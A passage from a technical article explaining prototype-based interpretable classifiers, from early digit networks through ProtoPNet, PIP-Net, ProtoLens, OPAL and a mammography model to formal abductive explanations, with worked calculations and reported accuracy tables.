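R₁ also reduces the distance between a prototype and a real example without forcing it to zero. All the decoded cars had the same "average" colour, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the prototypes lacked details such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore features that don't matter for the task. This is plausible, but a prototype that lies between several examples, or a decoder that blurs fine detail, could produce the same effect. A decoded prototype is an image generated from a stored vector, and it may differ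 from every picture in the training set.

### Accuracy on small images

The table compares the prototype network with similar networks that lack the prototype layer.

| Task | Prototype network | Comparable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.22% | 99.24% with a decoder, 99.23% without |
| Car angles | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.95% | 87.6% to 92.5% |

The differences on the first two tasks are tiny. The 0.02 percentage points on MNIST amount to two of its 10,000 test images, and the gap on the car task is one image out of 154. The range for Fashion-MNIST comes from results others had reported for networks of similar complexity. These tasks were easy even in 2017, and when every method scores near the top, we can't learn much about harder problems by comparing them. The results do show that a network can reduce each image to 15 distances and still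 classify digits as well as an ordinary network of the time.

### Reading the picture with its weights

With ten digits and 15 prototypes, W can't be −I, so the network learns W. Every prototype then has a weight for every class. The weights multiply distances, so a large negative weight links a prototype to a class by lowering that class's score as the input gets farther from the prototype. The table shows the weights of four prototypes for four of the ten digits.

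| What the decoded prototype looks like | Weight for 2 | Weight for 7 | Weight for 8 | Weight for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 | 3.64 | −22.36 | 4.04 | 1.78 |
| An 8 | 1.81 | 4.10 | −20.45 | −2.34 |
| A 2 | −13.31 | 1.59 | 3.18 | 2.19 |
| Another 2 | −2.69 | −4.82 | −4.14 | 4.95 |

For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit the picture resembles. The exception, in the bottom row, looks like a 2, but its weights for 7 and 8 are more negative than its weight for 2. If an input's squared distance to this prototype falls from 2 to 1, the score for 7 rises by 4.82 and the score for 8 by 4.14, while the score for 2 rises by only 2.69. Someone who saw only the picture would take an input's similarity to this prototype as evidence for a 2, when it is stronger evidence for a 7.

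Li and colleagues suggest that the three digits share this prototype. The 2 looks like a 7 if you cover its tail, and like an 8 if you join its upper-left end to its lower-right end. This may be right, but people supplied this interpretation after looking at the weights, and the picture alone would not have led anyone to it.

The weights also show that the network reaches its answer largely by elimination. When an input matches a prototype exactly, the distance is zero, so the prototype adds nothing to any score. The match helps because the prototype's class avoids a penalty. Suppose an image is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the 7 in the table and 1.5 from the 8. These distances lower the score for class 7 by about 2.2 points and the score for class 8 by about 30.7. A display that showed only the matching 7 would leave out most of the reason class 7 scored higher than class 8.

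Several prototypes can also belong to one class. Three of the 15 look like sixes written in different ways, each with a weight of about −11 for class 6. Li and colleagues describe a test image that was much closer to one of them than to the other two. Its distance from those two lowered its score for class 6, but the network still gave that class a probability of 99.99%. Fully explaining a digit's ten scores takes 150 products of a distance and a weight. That is far fewer steps than the encoder takes, but more than most people would want to check. Li and colleagues claim only that the design lets people partially trace a classification.

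### Prototypes for sentences

A decoder can draw a digit from 40 numbers, but turning a vector back into a readable sentence is harder. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) adapted the design to text by leaving out the decoder. They also dropped the reconstruction term because it made training unstable. To show what a prototype stands for, they listed the training sentences whose vectors are closest to it.

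Das and colleagues trained a classifier to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. They used 21,230 sentences, of which 35.2% contained propaganda, and their encoder was BART, a pre-trained language model. Sentences without propaganda may have nothing in common except its absence, so it is unclear what a typical one would be. They gave this class a single "negative" prototype and used the other 19 for propaganda. Training alternated between two steps. One moved the prototypes towards examples, which is the purpose of R₁. The other adjusted the encoder and weights so that examples gathered around the prototypes and received the right labels. They also removed the constant term that a final layer usually adds to each score, so that the scores depended only on the prototypes.

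The table shows the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| BART without prototypes | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours, using BART's vectors | 0.67 |
| Prototypes, without the negative one or alternating training | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx, without normalisation | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.75 |

The normalisation in the last two rows rescales the distances before the network applies the weights. It improved the explanations as well as the accuracy. Das and colleagues collected the five training sentences closest to each of the 20 prototypes. Of a possible 100 different sentences, they found only 17 without normalisation, so the explanations would have kept repeating the same few, and 88 with it. R₁ and R₂ don't prevent prototypes from crowding together, because they only encourage each prototype to be near some example and each example to be near some prototype.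 In a similar design, *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) counters crowding by adding a term that rewards distance between the prototypes.

In one example from Das and colleagues, the input says that a scandal has set off "a feeding frenzy" among internet sleuths. The similar sentences include one about people who see an investigation as a "witch hunt". The link may be loaded language, but both sentences are also about American political scandals, and the network doesn't show which similarity mattered. The published example highlights the propaganda phrases, but the model did not produce those highlights, and participants in the user studies did not see them. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) describes a later design that combines case-based reasoning with extraction by extracting a separate passage of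 the input for each prototype.

A prototype is also some distance from the sentence that represents it, and the network measures the input's distance to the prototype, not to the sentence. Suppose the input is 3 units from the prototype (in unsquared distance). If the sentence is 0.5 units from the prototype, the input and the sentence are between 2.5 and 3.5 units apart, so the sentence is a good stand-in. If the sentence is 2 units from the prototype, it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 units from the input. Displaying the distance from each prototype to its sentence would let readers judge how well the sentence represents the prototype.

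Das and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer links the prototypes to the prediction. This is correct for the prototypes and their distances, since moving a prototype changes a distance, which changes the scores. It isn't correct for the displayed sentences, because replacing one with another after training wouldn't change any prediction. The sentences are faithful only to the extent that they lie close to the prototypes.

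### Why two inputs end up close together

The distances have a direct and exact effect on the score, but nothing in the explanation accounts for the distances themselves. Some algebra from Snell and colleagues shows how much of the work this leaves out. When each class has one prototype and W is −I, the score for class k is

−‖z − p_k‖² = −‖z‖² + 2p_k·z − ‖p_k‖²

The term −‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The rest is a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, which is what the last layer of an ordinary neural classifier computes. In the earlier example, it gives 4 for class 4 and 3 for class 9, and therefore the same 73%. Snell and colleagues think such a simple rule works well because the encoder can learn all the complexity the task requires. When the network learns W, the ‖z‖² terms cancel only if the weights for each class have the same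 total, so the final step can be somewhat more flexible. Even then, the prototypes make only this final step readable, which is the simplest part of the network, while the more complicated encoder remains opaque.

The reconstruction term discourages the encoder from giving the same vector to images that look very different. If two images x and x′ shared a vector, the decoder would have to produce one picture for both, and its squared errors on the two would add up to at least ‖x − x′‖²/2. On the training digits, the average reconstruction error was 4.22 over 784 pixels, so a typical pixel was off by about 7% of the range from black to white. This is some reason to expect that digits with nearby vectors also look alike. It is no guarantee for images unlike those in training, where an attacker can exploit the difference between how close two vectors are and how similar the images look to a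 person.

ProtoTEx has no such term. How it measures similarity depends on BART's original training and on whatever helped it separate the two classes. Sourati and colleagues froze all but the last layer of their language models because training did not converge otherwise, so much of how their networks measure similarity between sentences must also come from the language models' original training.

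The choice of distance measure also affects which past case counts as most similar. Suppose an input's vector is (1, 1) and the prototypes are at (3, 3) and (1, 0). By squared distance, (1, 0) is closer, at 1 against 8. By cosine similarity, which considers only direction, (3, 3) is a perfect match. Snell and colleagues found squared distance much more accurate than cosine for few-shot learning. But Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, list several later prototype networks that use cosine similarity, and they cite work that credits it with most of the recent gains in accuracy. Designers choose the measure mainly for its accuracy, and the most accurate one may not pick the cases a person would find most alike.

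A single distance between whole cases also combines all their similarities and differences. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a cheesecake with strawberry topping, whose sauce may follow a recipe for strawberry pancakes while the rest follows one for plain cheesecake. Each recipe matches part of the dish very well, but neither is a close match for the whole dish.

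## Combining the two: comparing parts with parts

A bird, like the cheesecake with strawberry topping, may match different past cases in different parts. ProtoPNet, the network introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), labels a photograph by finding patches in it that resemble patches of its training photographs. For a clay-colored sparrow, its explanation can show a box around the bird's head, the head of another clay-colored sparrow from the training set, and a score for how alike the two heads are.

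Li, Chen and Rudin had all worked on the digit network. They dropped its decoder because it could not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

### From patches to a score sheet

ProtoPNet's early layers come from an ordinary image classifier. They turn a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128 to 512 numbers at each position. A part-prototype is a stored vector of the same length. Each class has ten part-prototypes, so a model covering 200 bird species has 2,000.

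For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d to every patch vector in the grid and converts it into a similarity:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when d is zero. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.10, a distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.62. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities as the prototype's score, and the position of that maximum in the grid determines where the box goes.

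The similarity approaches zero as the distance grows, so a part that looks nothing like the prototype hardly affects the result. In the digit network, by contrast, classification depended mostly on large distances, which lowered the scores of the wrong classes.

Finally, the network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. Chen and colleagues show part of this calculation for an image of a red-bellied woodpecker, with three of the ten prototypes for the correct species and three for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

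| Species of the prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The totals are 32.736 for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The three matches listed for the correct species supply only about half of its points, so they only partly explain its score.

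### Making a prototype a real patch

Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the network learns its patch vectors and prototypes together, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. The loss adds two terms to the classification error. The cluster cost is the squared distance from an image's closest patch to the closest prototype of its class, averaged over the training images. It resembles R₂ in the digit network, but applies to patches and only within a class. The separation cost falls as an image's patches get farther from the prototypes of other classes, which discourages prototypes of features that several species share.

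The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. In the digit network, R₁ only pulled prototypes toward real examples, whereas after projection each ProtoPNet prototype is exactly the vector of a real patch. ProtoPNet can therefore show the training image that a prototype came from, without needing a decoder.

The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and classes other than its own towards zero. This makes the network rely less on arguments such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay".

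Projection might make correct predictions wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that it won't if the prototypes move only a little and the correct class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9 points, however small the move. The woodpecker's lead of 15.9 exceeds this minimum, but a bird that is hard to identify may have a much smaller one. For photographs with a lead below the minimum, the evidence that projection is harmless has to come from measured accuracy. The proof also assumes final weights of exactly 1 and 0.

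The table gives that accuracy on the 200 bird species, for ProtoPNet and for the same networks without the prototype layer.

| Network supplying the early layers | ProtoPNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes improved the accuracy of the two oldest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 points. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best classifiers of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes.

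These photographs were cropped to boxes that people had drawn around the birds. On whole photographs, three ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7% separately and 80.8% together. Some prototypes represented background. Chen and colleagues could often recognise these prototypes because their closest training patches came from a mixture of species, and removed them automatically.

### PIP-Net

ProtoPNet's training pulls patches from the same class towards the same prototypes, whether or not the patches look alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is a problem with cartoons in which two children are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog. A network could use one prototype for both the sun and the dog and still classify every picture correctly, but its explanation might then match a dog with a sun.

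PIP-Net therefore learns its parts before it learns the classes. It makes two altered versions of each photograph, keeping the content recognisable to a person, and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network using information about which inputs belong together instead of labels.

At each position, the network divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes. If z′ and z″ are the two lists of shares for corresponding patches, the loss at that position is

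−log(z′ · z″)

where the dot product multiplies matching shares and adds the results. If both versions give 0.9 to one prototype and 0.1 to another, the product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If both split their shares evenly between two prototypes, the loss is 0.69. The loss is lowest when the two versions agree on one prototype and give it everything. Assigning every patch in the collection to the same prototype would also achieve this, so a second term penalises prototypes that don't appear anywhere in a batch of images.

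The second phase of training adds the labels. As in ProtoPNet, each prototype's score is its maximum over positions, but the final weights can't be negative, so finding a part can only raise a class's score. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. A photograph without any familiar parts gets a score near zero for every class, whereas the digit network could still give such an image a high probability. With a threshold that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs, a PIP-Net trained on pets accepted only 0.9% of car photographs but 12.9% of bird photographs.

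PIP-Net classified birds with 84.3% accuracy using 495 prototypes, about four of which contributed to the predicted class in a typical photograph. Part of its advantage over ProtoPNet comes from a newer network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, for the early layers. With the older ResNet-50, accuracy was 82.0%.

Nauta and colleagues also measured purity, which is how often the ten patches most similar to a prototype show the same body part. PIP-Net scored 0.93 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.65 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. This is good evidence that PIP-Net's parts are easier to recognise than ProtoPNet's. However, PIP-Net can detect whether a part is present but can't count how many there are.

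PIP-Net also has no projection step. Each of its prototypes is an output channel of the network rather than a stored patch, and PIP-Net illustrates it with the training patches to which that channel responds most. Replacing those patches with others would not change any prediction, as was also true of the sentences that ProtoTEx displays. PIP-Net's prototypes are purer than ProtoPNet's, but they are not past cases in the strict sense.

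### ProtoViT

ProtoViT, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), keeps projection but takes its patch vectors from a vision transformer. In one example, it correctly labels a barn swallow and ranks the tree swallow second. One of the white-breasted kingfisher's prototypes also matches the barn swallow's tail, apparently because both tails are blue. A reader can guess this by comparing the two patches side by side. A box around the tail or a photograph of a whole kingfisher would not support that guess as well.

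### A passage for each prototype

ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoViT find a part and compare it in the same step. The text classifier ProtoLens, from *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, first extracts a separate passage for each prototype and then compares the passage with that prototype.

It starts by cutting the text into short overlapping pieces (five words worked best), encoding each piece separately and measuring its cosine similarity to the prototype. A small network reads the resulting list of similarities and outputs a centre μ and a width σ. The word at position x then gets the weight

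min(max((R + σ − |μ − x|) / R, 0), 1)

where R sets how gradually the passage fades at its edges. With σ = 3 and R = 2, words up to three positions from the centre keep their full weight, a word four positions away gets half, and words five or more positions away get zero. The encoder reads the weighted text again, and the similarity between this new vector and the prototype goes into a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that gives the prediction.

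The table shows the three strongest matches in a positive film review and the three in a negative one.

| Extracted passage | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |
| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |
| "problems with this film: 1 cheap special effects…" | 0.657 | −0.956 | −0.63 |
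| "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" | 0.676 | −0.809 | −0.55 |
| "there was no character development" | 0.664 | −0.756 | −0.50 |

The passage about watching for two hours isn't obviously a complaint. ProtoLens matched it to a prototype whose typical sentences include "I had to force myself to sit through it", and that match contributes most of the negative score. An extractive rationale would have highlighted the passage without showing why it counted against the film. With the prototype, the reader can see the reason and dispute it, since people also sit through films they like.

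ProtoLens was 90.3% accurate on the film reviews, compared with 84.6% for a language model without prototypes. But a classifier that only counted words reached 87.7%, so the language model was a weak baseline. On hotel reviews the two were nearly equal, at 96.3% and 96.1%.

ProtoLens doesn't use strict projection either. During training, it repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of three similar training sentences, and it displays such sentences to show what the prototype means. Without these moves, accuracy on the film reviews fell to 88.6%.

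### Which designs exclude the rest of the input

Finding and comparing parts in one step does not guarantee that the rest of the image has no effect on the comparison. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the best-matching patch vector, but its early layers have already mixed in information from neighbouring patches. In ProtoViT, every patch can take in information from every other. Taking the maximum therefore acts like late masking in the bird classifiers of Aniraj and colleagues.

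ProtoLens comes closer because the encoder reads the text again after the weighting. If a word's weight is exactly zero and the program applies it before the encoder mixes the words, that word can affect the prototype's similarity only by helping to determine where the passage lies. Words at the passage's faded edges have nonzero weights, so they can still affect the similarity directly. The guarantee also covers only one prototype at a time. On film reviews, ProtoLens worked best with 40 prototypes, so a word has to fall outside all 40 passages before the guarantee covers the whole prediction.

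The full guarantee requires a third arrangement, in which a selector makes one hard selection and a prototype classifier replaces the predictor. The proof for extractive text classifiers covers any predictor, including one made of prototypes, as long as the design meets the same conditions. ProtoPNet's experiments did exclude everything outside the boxes around the birds, but people drew those boxes, which still contained plenty of grass and sky.

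Prototypes might also make some private codes easier to detect. If a selector picked a full stop to signal "positive", the score sheet would show a full stop matching a stored full stop, with a large positive weight. Prototypes would not help with the review that mentions Iran, because "disappointed" would match text from other disappointed reviewers well.

### ProtoQuant and OPAL

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) simplifies training by leaving a pre-trained network unchanged and adding a list of prototypes, usually about ten times as many as there are classes. For each patch vector in the training images, the most similar prototype moves towards that vector, without using any labels. The model then learns non-negative weights from prototypes to classes. Janusz and colleagues describe the prototypes as grounded in the training data, but this procedure tends to put a prototype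 at the centre of a cluster of patches rather than on an individual patch.

ProtoQuant also works on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes that had been difficult for part-prototypes. It reached 77.9% accuracy with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the plain network, and 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large, compared with 84.1%. Its explanations can be long. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten prototypes per bird species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2% and recovered to 86.1% only after further training.

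*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class five fixed directions in the latent space, all at right angles to one another, instead of learning prototypes. It trains the network to produce evidence along these directions. At each position in the image, the network divides a total of 1 among all the directions, then takes each direction's highest value across positions. The class score is highest when the evidence is spread evenly over the class's five directions. If the same amount of evidence lies along only one, its similarity to the class falls by a factor of √5, to about 45% of what it would be with an even spread.

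Competition between the directions keeps them from all responding to the same spot. Carretero and colleagues scored this overlap from 0 (every prototype of the class peaks at a different position) to 100 (all peak at the same position). On birds, the average score was 1.7 with the competition and 77.3 without it.

The next table compares accuracy on the 200 bird species. The figures for ProtoViT and its plain network come from Janusz and colleagues.

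| Design | What a prototype is | Accuracy | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | A training patch | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | A training patch | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Roughly a cluster centre | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | A fixed direction | 85.6% | 84.2% |

OPAL's reported gains over plain networks are measured against low baselines. Carretero and colleagues report 84.2% for plain ConvNeXt-Tiny and 72.6% for plain ResNet-50, while Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% and 84.5% for the same networks. Against the higher figures, OPAL's gains of 1.4 and 8.2 points would become losses of 2.8 and 3.7. Carretero and colleagues trained every network with the same settings, and a larger plain ConvNeXt did worse than the small one (82.1%), which suggests that the settings didn't suit the plain networks. ProtoViT's paper also reports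 higher accuracy than its plain transformers, but the comparison in the table puts it 1.5 points behind. A small loss of accuracy therefore seems more likely than a gain.

OPAL's supplementary results include two measures of how well prototypes correspond to body parts, both scored out of 100. Consistency is high if a prototype matches the same body part across test photographs of its class, and stability is high if it still matches that part after random noise is added to the photograph.

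| Design | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

LucidPPN, which uses a separate model to find parts, had the highest consistency (71.2) but a stability of only 66.3. PIP-Net's middling consistency is surprising given its purity of 0.93. One likely reason is that purity covers only the ten best matches for each prototype, while consistency also covers ordinary photographs, where the match may be poor. Purity also depends on grid size. When Janusz and colleagues gave PIP-Net a 7 × 7 grid instead of its usual finer one and let less of the network adapt, its purity fell to 0.34, below the 0.47 they report for ProtoQuant.

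In most of these newer designs, the pictures shown with a prototype are chosen afterwards as illustrations. Dropping projection simplifies training and lets several classes share a part, but the calculation no longer uses a specific training patch for each prototype, so the explanation can't show one.

### Classifying the edges of a breast mass

In medicine, an expert can often mark the part that matters. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz et al., 2021) adapts ProtoPNet to mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The model first classifies the margin, or edge, of a mass and then predicts cancer from that result alone. A margin may be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with lines radiating from it, which are a warning sign).

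The data were 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Barnett and colleagues excluded 579 masses with obscured margins, which are of little help in judging whether a mass is cancerous, and 41 of a rare type. That left 171 circumscribed, 220 indistinct and 125 spiculated masses. They kept 78 images for testing, all from patients who didn't appear in the training data.

Barnett and colleagues began with an ordinary ProtoPNet. It had high validation accuracy, but its prototypes responded to parts of the image with no medical relevance. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and they added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grew with a prototype's response outside the marked region if the prototype was of the correct margin type, and with its response anywhere in the image if it was of any other type. Images without detailed marks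 had a rectangle around the mass, and for these the penalty covered responses outside the rectangle.

They also replaced the maximum with the average of the nine highest similarities on a 14 × 14 grid, so that training doesn't depend on a single position. Removing unsuitable prototypes left 11 of the 15.

A separate step turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer:

m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

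probability = σ((m − 155) / 100)

Suppose the scores are −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated. Then m is 160 + 50 + 120 = 330, and the probability is about 85%. Most of that total comes from the low scores for the two less worrying margins, so here the model reaches its answer largely by elimination, as the digit network does.

The table gives the main results. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other two rows show how much of the strongest response fell inside the mass and inside the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked. For the plain network, VGG-16, these rows are based on the better of two post-hoc heat maps.

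| Measure | Barnett and colleagues' model | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Response inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 53% |
| Response inside the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 24% |

Just 30 detailed annotations moved the responses onto the mass without reducing accuracy, but more than half of the strongest response still fell outside the marked part of the margin.

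Barnett and colleagues also report that the model agreed with their radiologist more closely than radiologists in other studies agreed with one another. This comparison favors the model, because it was trained on margin labels from the same radiologist, while the radiologists in the other studies judged independently.

In predicting cancer itself, the model had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 without the restriction to margins and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information but were using ordinary monitors. With 75 test cases, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Barnett and colleagues argue that the probability alone would rarely change a doctor's decision, since guidelines recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of malignancy. The margin type and the matching patches give the doctor something to check, but the study didn't test whether doctors make better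 decisions with them.

The penalty also controls only where a prototype responds, so the vector for a patch on the margin can still contain information about nearby tissue. That information may reveal the patient's age or the equipment used.

### The same beak against a different background

To see how this can affect an explanation, suppose ProtoPNet has stored the beak of a clay-colored sparrow that was sitting on grass. Because the early layers have mixed in the surroundings, part of the stored patch vector describes the beak and part describes the grass. The squared distance to a new patch is then the sum of two terms, one for the difference in beaks and one for the difference in backgrounds.

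| New photograph | Beak difference | Background difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow on grass | 0 | 0.01 | 4.62 |
| Clay-colored sparrow by water | 0 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Another species on grass | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.40 |

The second bird's beak matches the stored beak exactly, yet the bird scores lower than a bird of another species that happens to be on grass. The explanation could look the same in all three cases, with a box around the new beak beside the stored one. A birdwatcher would think the second bird scored low because of its beak.

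If a selector removed the background from the new photograph before the early layers, and from the training photographs before projection, the background could no longer add to the distance. The first two birds would match perfectly, and the other species would score 2.49. Masking only the new photograph would not be enough, because the stored vector would still encode grass. The grass could still influence the label by affecting what the selector keeps.

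Trained networks do respond to changes of this kind. Janusz and colleagues report a benchmark that alters photographs in places that shouldn't matter to the matched parts. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and ProtoViT's from 85.4% to 82.8%. ProtoQuant lost only 0.35 points with a transformer, and its prototypes' scores barely changed, but the positions of the matches moved about as much as ProtoViT's did. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to inaccurate methods for displaying the positions. Another possibility is that many positions in a transformer hold much the same information, so the maximum can move between them without affecting the score. In that case the box shows the position with the highest value, but the evidence may also have come from other positions.

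Part-prototypes show the birdwatcher a region of the image and a similar patch from a training image, which together narrow down what the network may have used. But the region is less informative the more the patch vector depends on pixels outside it, and the training patch helps less if patches that are close in latent space don't look alike to people. When a score looks wrong, the birdwatcher can't tell from the two pictures which of these problems is responsible.

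## What each kind of explanation commits the model to

Showing a birdwatcher a rationale implies that the classifier computed its output from that part of the photograph alone, while showing a list of prototypes implies only that those similarities were the largest terms in the score. The first claim is stronger because, under the exclusion guarantee, two photographs with the same rationale must get the same output. Two photographs with the same largest similarities can still get different labels, because the smaller terms also affect the score.

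### One beak, two penguins

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an imaginary ProtoPNet that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives each prototype's weight for the two species and its similarity to the best-matching patch in two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in photograph A | Similarity in photograph B |
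|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the scores are

emperor = 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47

royal = 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115

and for photograph B they are

emperor = 10 × 6 + 10 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 137

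royal = 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115.

The network therefore labels A "royal penguin" and B "emperor penguin". Soria and colleagues define a ProtoPNet explanation as the k prototypes with the highest similarities. With k = 1, both photographs get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. This looks like a good reason for labeling A "royal penguin", but it is also evidence for "royal penguin" in B, which the network labeled "emperor penguin".

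An explanation could instead list the largest terms in the winning species' score, after multiplying by the weights. For B, it would then show the emperor's neck patch, which supplies 70 points. This improves the explanation of B but doesn't repair the explanation of A. The royal beak supplies 80 of the 115 points for "royal penguin" in both photographs, so it is the largest term in that score for both. The photographs differ in two features of the emperor penguin, which match B much better than A, and the explanation of A mentions neither.

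### How many prototypes guarantee a label

As a remedy, Soria and colleagues propose an "abductive latent explanation", a set of facts about the network's internal vectors such that every image for which they hold gets the same label. The idea comes from formal work on explanation, in which researchers look for a set of input features that is enough to determine the output. Soria and colleagues apply it to similarities with prototypes because they doubt that people can make sense of a list of pixels.

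Their simplest method lists prototypes in order of similarity, starting with the highest. No unlisted prototype can have a higher similarity than the last one listed, so that similarity is an upper bound for the rest. After each addition, the program calculates the worst case for the predicted class by assuming that unlisted prototypes favouring a rival are at the upper bound and that those favouring the predicted class are at zero. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list guarantees the label.

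For photograph A, the royal beak alone sets a ceiling of 8. In the worst case, the emperor penguin would then get 216 points and the royal penguin 120, so the label isn't guaranteed. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, lowers the ceiling to 3. The worst case is now 81 points for the emperor penguin and 95 for the royal penguin, so these two prototypes are enough to guarantee the label. The neck patch is on the list, even though it belongs to the other species, because a ceiling of 3 means the emperor's beak can't be a strong match.

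Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many prototypes the guarantee needed on average.

| Dataset | Accuracy | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Car models | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
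| Pets | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On every dataset except the digits, the average number of prototypes needed was above ten, the usual number in an explanation. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations for these networks are misleading. That is somewhat too strong, because an average of 12.3 for correctly labelled cars suggests that many cars needed ten or fewer. The worst case also allows hundreds of prototypes to reach their upper limits together, which real photographs may never do, so a shorter list might determine the label in practice. But the results show that a short list of matches is seldom a sufficient reason for the label. The complete lists aren't a good substitute, because nobody can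 check 239 bird patches, as Soria and colleagues acknowledge.

Wrong predictions needed longer lists on all six datasets where the comparison was possible. This is probably because a wrong label often wins by a narrow margin, so it takes more facts to rule out every way the prediction could change.

Soria and colleagues also tried to shorten the explanations with geometry. The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so a patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from the others. If a patch is 1 unit from prototype P, and P is 5 units from prototype Q, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from Q. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to Q is then at most 0.06. These explanations list pairs of a patch and a prototype. After the program had removed every pair it could do without, explanations for correctly labelled birds contained 671 pairs on average.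 A list of 217 prototypes counts as about 10,600 pairs, because each similarity is a maximum over 49 positions. Explanations for wrongly labelled birds needed all 98,000 pairs.

### Guarantees for other prototype networks

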